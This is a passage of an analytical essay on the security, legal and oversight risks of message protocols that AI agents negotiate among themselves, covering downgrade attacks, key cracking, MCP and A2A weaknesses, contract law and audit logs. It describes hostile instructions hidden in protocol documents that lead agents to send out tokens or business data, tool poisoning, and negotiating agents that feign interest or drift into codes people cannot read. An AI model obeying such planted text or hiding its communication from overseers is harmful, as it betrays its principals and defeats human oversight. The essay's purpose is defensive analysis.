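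DKIM's original specification also left a lasting weakness. *Most DKIM Keys Seen in 2021 Were 2K RSA* (2022) explains that it required keys of at least 1,024 bits for long-term use but also required receivers to accept shorter ones. Five years later, someone cracked Google's 512-bit key and sent forged email to the company's founders. The IETF made 1,024 bits the minimum in 2018. Yet Strotmann, in *Emails*, describes researchers who cracked a 512-bit key in late 2024 for about €8 and used it to send a forged message that Yahoo, Tuta and Mailfence all delivered. In April 2026, Misle (2026), of the email security company Red Sift, found that 6 of 19 mailbox providers still accepted such keys.

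Few senders now use keys that short. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* reports that 1,726 of 476,617 domains had keys under the minimum. A provider could therefore reject such short keys without losing much mail or waiting for anyone else. Neglect probably explains this part of the debt better than lock-in does.

### Why networks believe false routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. BGP dates from 1989 and has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to a larger carrier, which passed it on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

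The main repair is a system of signed statements about which network may announce which addresses. A network that checks them can discard an announcement that originates from the wrong network. The regional address registries began offering the necessary certificates in 2011, and the share of IPv4 routes covered by the statements passed half in May 2024. The statements protect routes only if other networks check them, but most of the largest carriers now do, which also protects many of their customers.

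These checks cover only where a route starts, so an attacker can still claim to be one step away from the rightful network. BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, would stop this by having each network along a route sign the announcement. Almost no networks use it, because its protection ends at the first network that doesn't take part. Origin checks spread, though slowly, because a few large carriers could make them useful even if other networks didn't adopt them.

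Agents inherit the security weaknesses of older internet standards even if their own protocols are new. Chang and colleagues base identity in the Agent Network Protocol on documents that agents publish on ordinary web servers, and A2A cards also have web addresses. In February 2022, attackers used a false route to obtain a valid web certificate for a server that the South Korean cryptocurrency service KLAYswap relied on. They then sent KLAYswap's users altered code and stole about $1.9 million. An agent that fetched a card or an identity document over a hijacked route could be fooled in the same way.

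### How an attacker gets two strong parties to accept a weak option

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so the designers of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, included deliberately weak options for foreign users. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept the weak options. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and servers use them. This is a downgrade attack, in which someone interferes with a negotiation so that both sides use weaker security than they could have.

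The first of the two attacks, FREAK, worked as follows:

1. The browser offered the server a list of strong options. The attacker, sitting between them, replaced it with a request for export-grade RSA.
2. The server answered with a weak 512-bit key and signed it with its normal, strong one.
3. The browser hadn't asked for a weak key and should have stopped, but a bug in several browsers made them accept it.
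4. The attacker, having factored the weak key, read the secret that the browser sent and forged the closing messages in which each side confirms what was said.

Factoring the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it in advance. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack.

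Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, needed no bug in the browser. It used the weak export version of Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret key. The server signed its half of the exchange but not which version it had chosen, so a browser that had asked for the strong version couldn't tell that the server was using the weak one. The attack affected 8.4% of secure sites in the top million. Most of these used the same published prime number, and after a week of preparation on that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

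TLS 1.3 removed the weak options, and its servers sign a summary of the whole conversation, including the browser's original offer. Email has a cruder form of the problem, because servers usually encrypt a message if both can, and an attacker who deletes the offer of encryption gets the message in plain text. Two later additions, MTA-STS and DANE, prevent this, according to Portland State University's *Email Security*. Each domain has to set one of them up.

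### Downgrades when agents negotiate the protocol

Agora lets agents negotiate the whole message format, including whether orders carry signatures, while TLS negotiates a few settings from a fixed list. Suppose the restaurant's agent proposes signed orders and the supplier's agent agrees, but a marketplace that relays their messages replaces the reply with "rejected". The restaurant's agent may then try the old unsigned format. The hash in an Agora message would confirm that both agents were using the same document, but not that both had been willing to use a better one. If the agents signed a record of every offer, as TLS 1.3 servers do, they could detect the tampering.

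Signatures wouldn't help if the agent at the other end argued for the less secure option. A thief posing as a restaurant might claim that its signing service is down and that tonight's order is urgent. Unlike TLS software, a language model could be persuaded by this excuse. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too early, although its experiments concerned prices and goods and didn't test this explanation. A model would be safer if its principal had set a minimum level of security that it couldn't negotiate away.

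Chang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by encrypting messages at a layer below the negotiation, so the agents don't have to trust the relay, which can forward their messages but can't read them. The agents can still agree on a format that omits something important, such as a limit on the size of an order.

Supporting more than one version of a human-written protocol can create the same vulnerability. If a company's client uses the compatibility mode that Ghumare describes to retry with A2A 0.3 whenever 1.0 fails, anyone who can make 1.0 fail can force the client to use 0.3. Attackers could do the same to browsers that fell back to SSL 3 when connections using newer protocols failed.

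### Old keys become cheaper to attack

RSA, a method of encryption and signing, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. Longer keys are harder to break. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported two results on 1,024-bit keys (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). US standards no longer allow keys of this length for new signatures, but many old systems still use them.

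The first result was a forged signature. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the method dates from 2007 and works without recovering the private key. Another group had carried it out in September 2026, using 1,380 core-years (years of work by one processor core) over five months. Two DeepMind agents repeated it on the same key in under four days, using 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and debugged it without human help. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation.

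The second result was a plan for factoring many keys at once, in which one large preparation serves all of them.

| Attack on 1,024-bit keys | Saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a signature that has no padding (fixed filler) | 3.5 times cheaper | Carried out on a test key with simulated signing hardware |
| Forging a padded signature on a short hash | About 1,600 times cheaper than the older method | Estimate; not yet run at a realistic size |
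| Factoring each further key after a shared preparation | About 30 times cheaper | Mathematical model; not yet implemented |

None of this immediately endangers most systems. The forgery needs about four billion signatures on data the attacker chooses, and it doesn't apply to a device that hashes each message itself, as mail servers do for DKIM. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

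Factoring in bulk is more relevant to email, because anyone can collect DKIM's public keys. Strotmann reports that in mid-2024 almost half of the keys on some 475,000 domains were 1,024 bits or shorter. Factoring one 1,024-bit key would take at least 500,000 core-years, so factoring a hundred separately would take 50 million. If the preparation takes as much computation as factoring one key, and each key then takes a thirtieth of that, the total falls to about 2.2 million. The 300,000 cores that DeepMind used at its peak would still need seven years. But the work per key falls as the number of old keys to factor together rises, so a domain with an unimportant key is no longer safe just because nobody would bother to attack it alone.

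The US National Security Agency said in a joint statement on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that it saw no immediate and widespread threat. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that there is no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. The government is nonetheless hurrying its move to algorithms that should resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a presidential order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

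Agents that write protocols need to plan for replacing cryptographic algorithms. If a document names only one algorithm, it will become unsafe when someone breaks that algorithm, and nobody can amend an Agora document in place. Letting the parties choose their algorithm makes the protocol easier to repair, but an attacker may be able to push them into using a weaker one.

### The record of MCP and A2A

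Like SMTP, MCP began without authentication in its core protocol, which was first specified in November 2024. Many early servers ran on the same computer as the agent that used them, so the omission seemed tolerable. Developers then put servers on the open internet. In March 2025 the specification added authorisation rules based on OAuth, which lets someone give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. In June it began requiring clients to say which server an access token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't use the token elsewhere. Authorisation remained optional in both versions.

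Three studies in 2025 found security weaknesses in MCP servers. Knostic, a security company, located 1,862 servers on the internet and manually checked 119, all of which listed their tools without requiring authentication. Astrix, another security company, examined more than 5,000 open-source servers and found that 88% needed a credential, but 53% relied on fixed keys that seldom change, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In an academic study of 1,899 open-source servers, 7.2% had ordinary security flaws and another 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model that reads it.

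These figures may overstate the problem, because both companies sell protection for agents, a list of tools is less sensitive than permission to use them, and some servers are meant to be public. The counts also predate the July 2026 version of MCP. Even so, they show that a better specification doesn't repair servers already built, as also happened with DKIM's minimum key length.

A2A had a better start, because from its launch in April 2025 an agent's card could state which common web login method the agent required. But the first version had no way to prove who wrote the card. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, version 1.0 addressed impersonation with signed cards. A signature identifies the author, but the card can still contain false claims. In the month A2A launched, the security company Trustwave showed that an agent could attract tasks meant for others by exaggerating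 its abilities in its card, because a language model read the description when choosing which agent to give a task to.

MCP's maintainers added security protections in four months, whereas email took more than twenty years to begin adding them. They could do so because MCP had a specification to amend and a public place to announce the change, both of which the restaurant format lacks.

### Many private protocols or a few shared ones

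A group of 100 agents contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If each pair wrote its own protocol and each agent in the pair wrote its own code for it, the group would have 9,900 small programs that nobody outside the pair had tested. If one in a hundred had a serious flaw, about 99 programs would be flawed.

Real groups would write fewer programs, since most agents never deal with most others. Agora's demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 servers, so there were at most 1,275 assistant-server pairs, and the agents shared their protocol documents. If 100 agents shared 20 protocols and each agent used five of them, they would need 500 programs, of which about five would be flawed at the same error rate.

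Sharing also gives testers a better chance of finding a flaw, but it makes a missed flaw more valuable to an attacker, as in Logjam, where many servers used the same prime. In 2014, Heartbleed, a bug in one popular encryption library, exposed about half a million trusted websites at once. Private formats avoid that kind of common failure. They also used to be safer because few attackers would spend weeks studying a format that only two companies used, but that is a poor defence against agents that can study code with little effort.

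### Hostile instructions in a protocol document

An agent has to read a protocol document to implement it, and a language model may treat anything it reads as an instruction. An attacker could write a useful document for ordering vegetables and add a sentence telling the agent to send its access tokens to a certain address "for verification". Agora's hash would not reveal the attack, because it would only prove that nobody had altered the document.

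A careful attacker could disguise a harmful instruction as an ordinary part of a specification. The document might define an "error-checking" field that must contain the last three orders, or tell agents to report failed deliveries to an outside address. An agent that followed it would write a routine that sent out its principal's business information every morning. Because the routine runs without the model, no model would check the request again. Other agents might adopt the document because it was popular.

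*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a related attack on teams of agents, including ones built with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker needed no special access, only a forged file where an agent might read it. Testing the coordinating agent alone usually didn't reveal the failure, which appeared only when other agents read for it. The exact failure rates are uncertain because two measurements of the same fact differed 13% of the time. The forgeries contained false facts rather than protocols, but a company whose main agent delegates reading specifications to a cheaper one would have the same weakness.

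An attacker can also mislead a model by posting a doctored copy of a human-written standard. But an RFC has a known publisher, and many people have read it before an agent does, whereas a document that two strangers' agents wrote last week has probably had no human readers.

### What agents could test and prove

Agents may also be better than people at finding flaws before anyone depends on a protocol. HAWK was a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating as a defence against quantum computers. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model developed an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that its designers then withdrew it. For the smallest test version, the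 attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

HAWK was still a candidate, so withdrawing it didn't force any users to switch. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there couldn't be a better time for AI to get good at this work, as long as it doesn't break every hard problem the new algorithms rely on. A standards process gives such attacks years to appear. Two agents that agree on a format in three messages and start using it would have to add a delay to allow time for this.

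Testing finds flaws but can't show that none remain, so designers of important protocols also use formal verification. They describe the protocol and the attacker's powers in a precise language, state what must always be true, and use software to prove it or find a counterexample. The IETF invited such analysis of TLS 1.3 while the design could still change. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft and found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves late in a connection would let an attacker impersonate them. The working group changed the design before publishing the standard in 2018.

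Agents could make such proofs common. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents write quantum algorithms together with proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. Similarly, the supplier's agent could send a format with a proof that nobody without a restaurant's key can place an order in its name. The restaurant's agent could check the proof without trusting the supplier or the model that wrote it. The agents would have to replace their plain-text document with a formal one. That work would make little sense for a weather forecast format that saves two cents per use, but it might be worthwhile for a format that is used to order millions of dollars' worth of food or that thousands of agents share.

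Someone still has to read the theorem and its conditions. *Lean-QuantumAlg* proves that a quantum program can factor a 2,048-bit RSA key with a probability of at least 99%. The result holds only if the two primes, *p* and *q*, are different, each has 1,024 bits, and the largest number that divides both *p* − 1 and *q* − 1 is below 2^181. These conditions are reasonable, but a theorem about a food order could depend on an unreasonable one, such as every restaurant keeping its key secret from its delivery firm.

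The history of verified protocols has several examples of harmless-looking gaps:

- **An assumption that users break.** In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on TLS 1.3 in cases where two machines share a secret key and either can start the conversation. An attacker could reflect a machine's messages back to it, so that it talked to itself and thought it was talking to its partner. Earlier proofs had assumed that each machine kept to one role.
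- **A step outside the model.** Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network keeps its key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens tricked devices into installing the same key twice, which reset a counter and exposed data. The key stayed secret, so the proof still held, but it hadn't covered when a device should install the key.
- **Faulty code underneath.** Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of real keys that are easy to factor because they contain long runs of zeros where there should be random bits. The company traced many of them to a software bug. A proof that a protocol is secure normally takes random keys for granted.

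A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to state. The two agents could prove that every order is authentic and unreadable to outsiders, and the format would still have no room for an allergy note. A proof wouldn't get the format installed, either. If several hundred restaurants already send unsigned orders, a supplier with a fully verified replacement must still decide when to start refusing unsigned orders.

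## Who is legally bound, and who can check the agreement

A restaurant normally owes nothing for fish that a stranger ordered in its name, so the supplier bears the loss. The restaurant is in a weaker position if its own agent placed the order, even if nobody there wanted the fish or saw the message. Courts and legislatures have dealt for decades with software that places orders, but rarely with software that writes the rules for later orders.

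### Contracts that nobody read

The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has enacted in some form. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it, which includes a web shop's checkout as well as a language-model agent. The official comments treat such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

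The restaurant chain therefore can't escape an agreement merely because its managers never saw it. Section 14 leaves other questions, including what the terms are, to ordinary contract law.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar result in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid just because automated systems made it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree beforehand on who is responsible for a system's actions. If they haven't, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system to carry it out.

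Both texts bind the principal. The agent can't be a party, since it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages, and neither text binds a company merely because it built the model. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't answer a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

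Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

### When the software does something unexpected

The best-known case about trading software that went wrong comes from Singapore. The company B2C2 ran a program that sold cryptocurrency on an exchange operated by Quoine. The program normally set its prices from market data, but its programmer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the data ran out. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off the data. The exchange's software then bought ether for some customers at roughly the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2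 sued.

A party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. Programs don't know anything, so in a 2020 case about trades made by software, most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer at B2C2, a trading firm, had known when he wrote its program. He hadn't set the program's fallback price to exploit anyone's error, so B2C2 won.

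That test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the figure it offers. The test in the UNCITRAL model law is instead based on what the parties expected and knew. A supplier can't rely on an order if the restaurant couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the restaurant didn't expect it. The restaurant has a good case if its agent orders 1,800 crates of tomatoes instead of 18, but a poor one if the agent orders 18 crates instead of 18 bags, because nothing about that order looks odd. It is also unclear what a supplier "should have known" when no person there reads the orders. A court might ask what a sensible automatic check would have caught.

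UETA has a narrower rule on errors. A person who types 100 instead of 10 into a seller's system can undo the order if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. The rule does not cover a company whose agent makes the mistake.

Protocol design also matters under another part of UETA. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the order format requires the supplier's agent to repeat each order back, and the agent skips this step. The restaurant might then avoid paying for an obvious error. If the two agents had dropped the confirmation step from the protocol to save a few tokens, the restaurant would have lost this protection, probably without either principal noticing.

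### Why a protocol is harder than a price

A deal on the price of tomatoes ends with delivery and payment, but a protocol governs every later order, and it is less clear that the principal gave the agent the power to agree to that. The model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". A restaurant that sets up an agent to buy vegetables clearly uses it for that, but perhaps not for accepting a year of orders that it can't cancel after 6 p.m. When the buyer is a human employee, courts already ask what the other side could reasonably believe the employee had authority to do. A purchasing clerk can usually place an order but not sign away the company's rights for years. Courts might borrow that approach for AI agents, though it fits awkwardly with treating them as tools, since the question of authority doesn't arise for a tool.

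Agents can also adopt a format without agreeing on what it means. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and each side had a different one in mind. The court ruled for the buyer, and lawyers now cite the case for the rule that there may be no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an ambiguous term and neither had reason to know what the other meant. A court could likewise find no contract in the order for 18 coffees that one agent read as bags and the other as crates. After months of orders, however, a court could infer what the number meant from what the two sides had previously delivered and paid for.

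A contract generally binds only its parties, so the café that had no say in the short format isn't legally bound by it. But if the café starts ordering in that format because the supplier accepts nothing else, a court could decide that it has accepted the format's terms, including the cancellation deadline, even if nobody at the café signed anything.

The diner with an allergy never orders from the supplier, so would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. In the EU, a revised directive on defective products explicitly covers software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The diner would still have to show that the software was defective, which could be difficult if it correctly followed a format with no room for allergy notes.

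Companies dealt with much of this decades ago, when they began sending orders between computers in fixed formats, a practice called electronic data interchange. They usually signed a contract about the messages first. The American Bar Association published a model contract in 1990, and the European Commission recommended one in 1994. Both covered which formats the companies would use, when a message counted as received, and what to do if it arrived garbled. People at the restaurant and the supplier could sign a similar contract that settles who pays for errors and lets their agents change details of the format, such as the order of the fields, within its terms.

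### When competitors share a format

Competition law also limits what companies may agree on, whether or not they use agents. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on standards that meets four conditions will normally not restrict competition.

| Condition | A format that a few suppliers' agents negotiate privately |
|---|---|
| Competitors in the affected markets can take part | Fails, because the other suppliers don't know about the negotiation |
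| The procedure is transparent | Fails, even if the agents publish the finished document |
| The participants have no obligation to comply | Passes if each supplier remains free to accept other formats |
| Everyone has access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Passes if the document is public and nobody charges for it or enforces a patent unfairly |

Agents could probably meet all four if their principals told them to. They could announce a proposed format, invite every supplier's agent to comment, and publish the objections and answers with the result. Software could do this far faster than a standards body. But transparency under the guidelines means that people with an interest can follow the work in good time at each stage. If the process took three seconds, the café's owner would have almost no chance to follow it, and none without an agent. Open participation also mainly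 protects competitors, so a rival supplier would have a stronger claim to take part than the café, which is a customer.

An agreement that fails a condition can still be legal, but the companies must then consider its actual effect on competition. A format that two small suppliers share is unlikely to do harm when customers have plenty of alternatives, so the guidelines matter most for the formats that are hardest to avoid.

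They would miss some of those too. The restaurant and its supplier aren't competitors, so their first agreement falls under the ordinary rules for supply contracts. If other suppliers each copy the format on their own, they haven't agreed on anything. A supplier that refuses all other formats is acting alone, and EU law restricts that mainly when a company is dominant in its market. A format could therefore spread by copying until every restaurant needed it, without any company breaking competition law.

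Suppliers would face more legal risk if their agents used the shared format to exchange planned prices. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm, because the company controls the algorithm much as it controls an employee. A manager who had never read the format would have little defence.

An open process can also be abused. In 1980 a US association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model safety code. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest of the steel companies could be liable under competition law. A company with thousands of agents could pack a vote far more cheaply, so a process open to every agent would need some way to tell how many principals the agents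 represented.

### Whether a platform can refuse an agent

A supplier that doesn't like a customer's agent might want to keep it out altogether. Amazon has been trying to keep out an agent from Perplexity, an AI company, since 2025.

The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, shops on Amazon through the user's account. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) says that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

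Amazon wanted to control its store, but it also had other complaints. According to Chaffer in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that the assistant falsely identified itself as Google Chrome, exposed customers to security risks and generated views of advertisements that no person had seen, which Amazon then had to filter out at some expense. Perplexity replied that Comet was the customer's authorised representative.

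Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission made no difference.

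The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the court saw the user as the one accessing Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

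On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity and left its ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

The ruling weakens one way of refusing an agent, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to deal with agents on their terms, such as by accepting a message format that Comet proposes. According to Retail Insight Network (2026), the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principles on AI agents or on liability under other laws. Amazon can presumably still try to block the assistant technically, close the accounts of customers who break its terms, or sue for breach of contract. Similarly, the supplier can insist on its own format, but it may struggle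 to use a law against computer intrusion to stop a café's agent from filling in the supplier's online order form.

The court's reasoning may not extend to more independent agents. Comet's assistant works in the user's browser and relies on the user's directions. An agent that ran on a company's servers for weeks and decided when to order would look less like a tool the customer was using. Before the appeal, Chaffer proposed that the customer's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for and that the platform's permission should determine where it may act. For now, the Ninth Circuit has left platforms with less control than Chaffer proposed.

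### Whether people can read what agents agreed

Under both UETA and the UNCITRAL model law, people can be bound by terms they never read. That is tolerable if they could have read the terms, which depends largely on why the agents wrote them down.

Agora's protocol documents have to define their terms for agents that did not take part in the negotiation. People can read these definitions too, so the messages themselves can be unreadable without doing much harm. A restaurant manager would need the document to understand that the order "7, 12, 0600, 1" is for twelve of item 7 at six in the morning, with substitutes allowed. Engineers use RFCs to read internet traffic in much the same way.

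Agents that develop a code through practice don't need a document. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained agents to divide a set of books, hats and balls that each agent valued differently. They first trained a model on 5,808 conversations between people, then had copies practise against each other and rewarded them for the value of the items they won. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from English, because the reward depended on the deal, not the language. The researchers prevented this by letting only one copy learn during practice.

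Facebook researchers wanted AI agents that could bargain with people, so they adjusted the agents' training. News stories claimed instead that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented a secret language. A less famous result is more relevant to written agreements. Some of the agents that kept to English learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so they could later concede it. A principal who read every word of such a negotiation might still misjudge which items the agent valued.

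Satwik Kottur and colleagues, in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), studied what makes an invented code readable. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another had to find out two of these by asking questions. When the answering agent had enough symbols to give each of the 64 possible objects its own, the pair did well on objects they had practised with, but the symbols had no parts that a person could interpret. When the researchers cut the number of symbols and removed the answering agent's memory of earlier questions, it began to answer each question about colour, shape or style separately, which people could follow.

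A limit on the agents therefore made their code easier to read, whereas the shortage of time in *GlossoGen* had the opposite effect. The two experiments used very different agents, but the agents in both gained nothing from being understood by people. Rewarding readability can help. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained mainly to get correct answers mixed languages in its written reasoning. A reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered the model's scores.

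Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures that can arise when agents interact. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. The use of ordinary language could be one of them. Today's models learned to communicate mostly from human text, so they start out using English, but agents trained together for long enough on saving tokens or winning deals might move away from it.

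Even a clear document has limits as a check. The program that an agent writes from it may not follow it, and two agents may develop habits that neither adds to the text. Reading the documents also takes time. At five minutes each, a supplier with 300 private formats would need 25 hours to read them all once.

### The IETF's AUDIT session

A readable document shows what the agents agreed to do, but a dispute usually also depends on what they did and who had authorised it. The IETF held a session on this subject in San Francisco in November 2026, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability).

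In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested a "Birds of a Feather" meeting in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that existing logs can't reliably show who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined that request on 6 July. A second attempt succeeded, and the "Birds of a Feather" meeting took place in November, with time on the agenda for discussing a draft charter.

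*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

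Kühlewind and Birkholz want each participant to record its own part:

| Who makes the record | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The user's side | What the user asked for and approved |
| Each agent | Its decisions and actions, and the tasks it passed to other agents |
| Each outside service | What it carried out |

Messages would carry shared identifiers so that someone could later link the records into a single chain. The records would also show how each agent's authority changed. This matters when, for example, an agent manages a company's purchasing for weeks, during which people may approve some orders and change the rules for others.

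An agent could leave its own mistakes out of its log, so the draft keeps records in a store separate from the agent. It also allows for an independent log that makes it hard to deny later that a record existed. Agents could instead send copies of their records to each other's stores, which would be simpler but require more trust in the companies that run them.

The records are meant to help a traveller support a refund claim, a company check its agents, and a regulator confirm that someone had authorised a payment. All of these uses come after the event, since the draft leaves out using records to stop an agent while it is working. According to the IETF agenda, the session was to cover an ordinary user's needs, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text.

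It is not yet clear whether the IESG will approve a charter for a working group, and the architecture is still only a proposal by two authors.

The restaurant could use such records to show that it had asked for 18 bags of coffee and that the supplier's agent had changed the bags to crates. The records would be less useful if both agents had correctly followed a bad format. They would show that everyone had the necessary authority and did what the format required, but the café would still have no one to complain to about the missing field.

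Detailed records also create a privacy problem. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meetings, Flanagan (2026) accepts that establishing liability may be the strongest reason to identify agents. But she points out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it. A record of intent can reveal much more than a record of web pages visited. In her example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the chain needs to know all of that, but linked records could let one of them work it out. If the restaurant's format did carry allergy notes, the same records could give a marketplace or an auditor a list of diners' medical conditions, unless the restaurant removed the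 names first.

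## Which safeguards answer which failures

Audit records help people work out who was at fault after an order goes wrong. Other safeguards could act earlier, while a protocol is spreading or before anyone uses it. Engineers have tried most of them on protocols that people wrote, so the evidence comes mainly from browsers, encryption and the domain name system. There is little direct evidence on whether they would work on protocols that agents write.

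### Expiry dates

The simplest protection against lock-in is an end date. The restaurant and its supplier could state in their document that the short order format expires after 24 weeks. After that, each company's software would refuse messages in that format until the agents agreed on a new version. Under Agora, a document with a later date would count as a new protocol.

Google's Chrome browser already sets end dates for experimental features. In an "origin trial", websites can sign up to use a new feature before Google decides whether to make it permanent. According to Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, a trial can run for about 24 weeks. To extend it, the feature's developers must show substantial progress and get consent from at least one designated approver.

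Google can enforce the date because it controls the browser. Nobody has that control over a format that two agents wrote, so a supplier that preferred the old version could keep accepting it.

Renegotiation would cost two firms very little. Agora's agents spent $0.043 on their weather protocol and its routines. If they renegotiated every 24 weeks and used the protocol daily, this would add about a fortieth of a cent to each use. A thousand firms would find it harder, because they would all have to switch to the same new version at about the same time. Each agent would find it easiest to renew the old text unchanged.

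Google required websites in one trial to renew their permission every six weeks, which took only a few minutes according to its *Increasing the Privacy Sandbox Relevance and Measurement origin trial to 5%*. A renewal that easy shows who still uses a feature but doesn't make anyone reconsider it. Agents might reconsider a protocol if they had to report which orders had failed and who had complained before renewing it. Moriondo raised the idea of a dedicated agent to decide when a protocol document should expire, but left open what rules should govern renegotiation after a failure.

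### A guaranteed fallback

When a format expires or fails, companies need another way to place orders. A supplier's promise to keep accepting orders in English would protect the café and could also give these companies a fallback.

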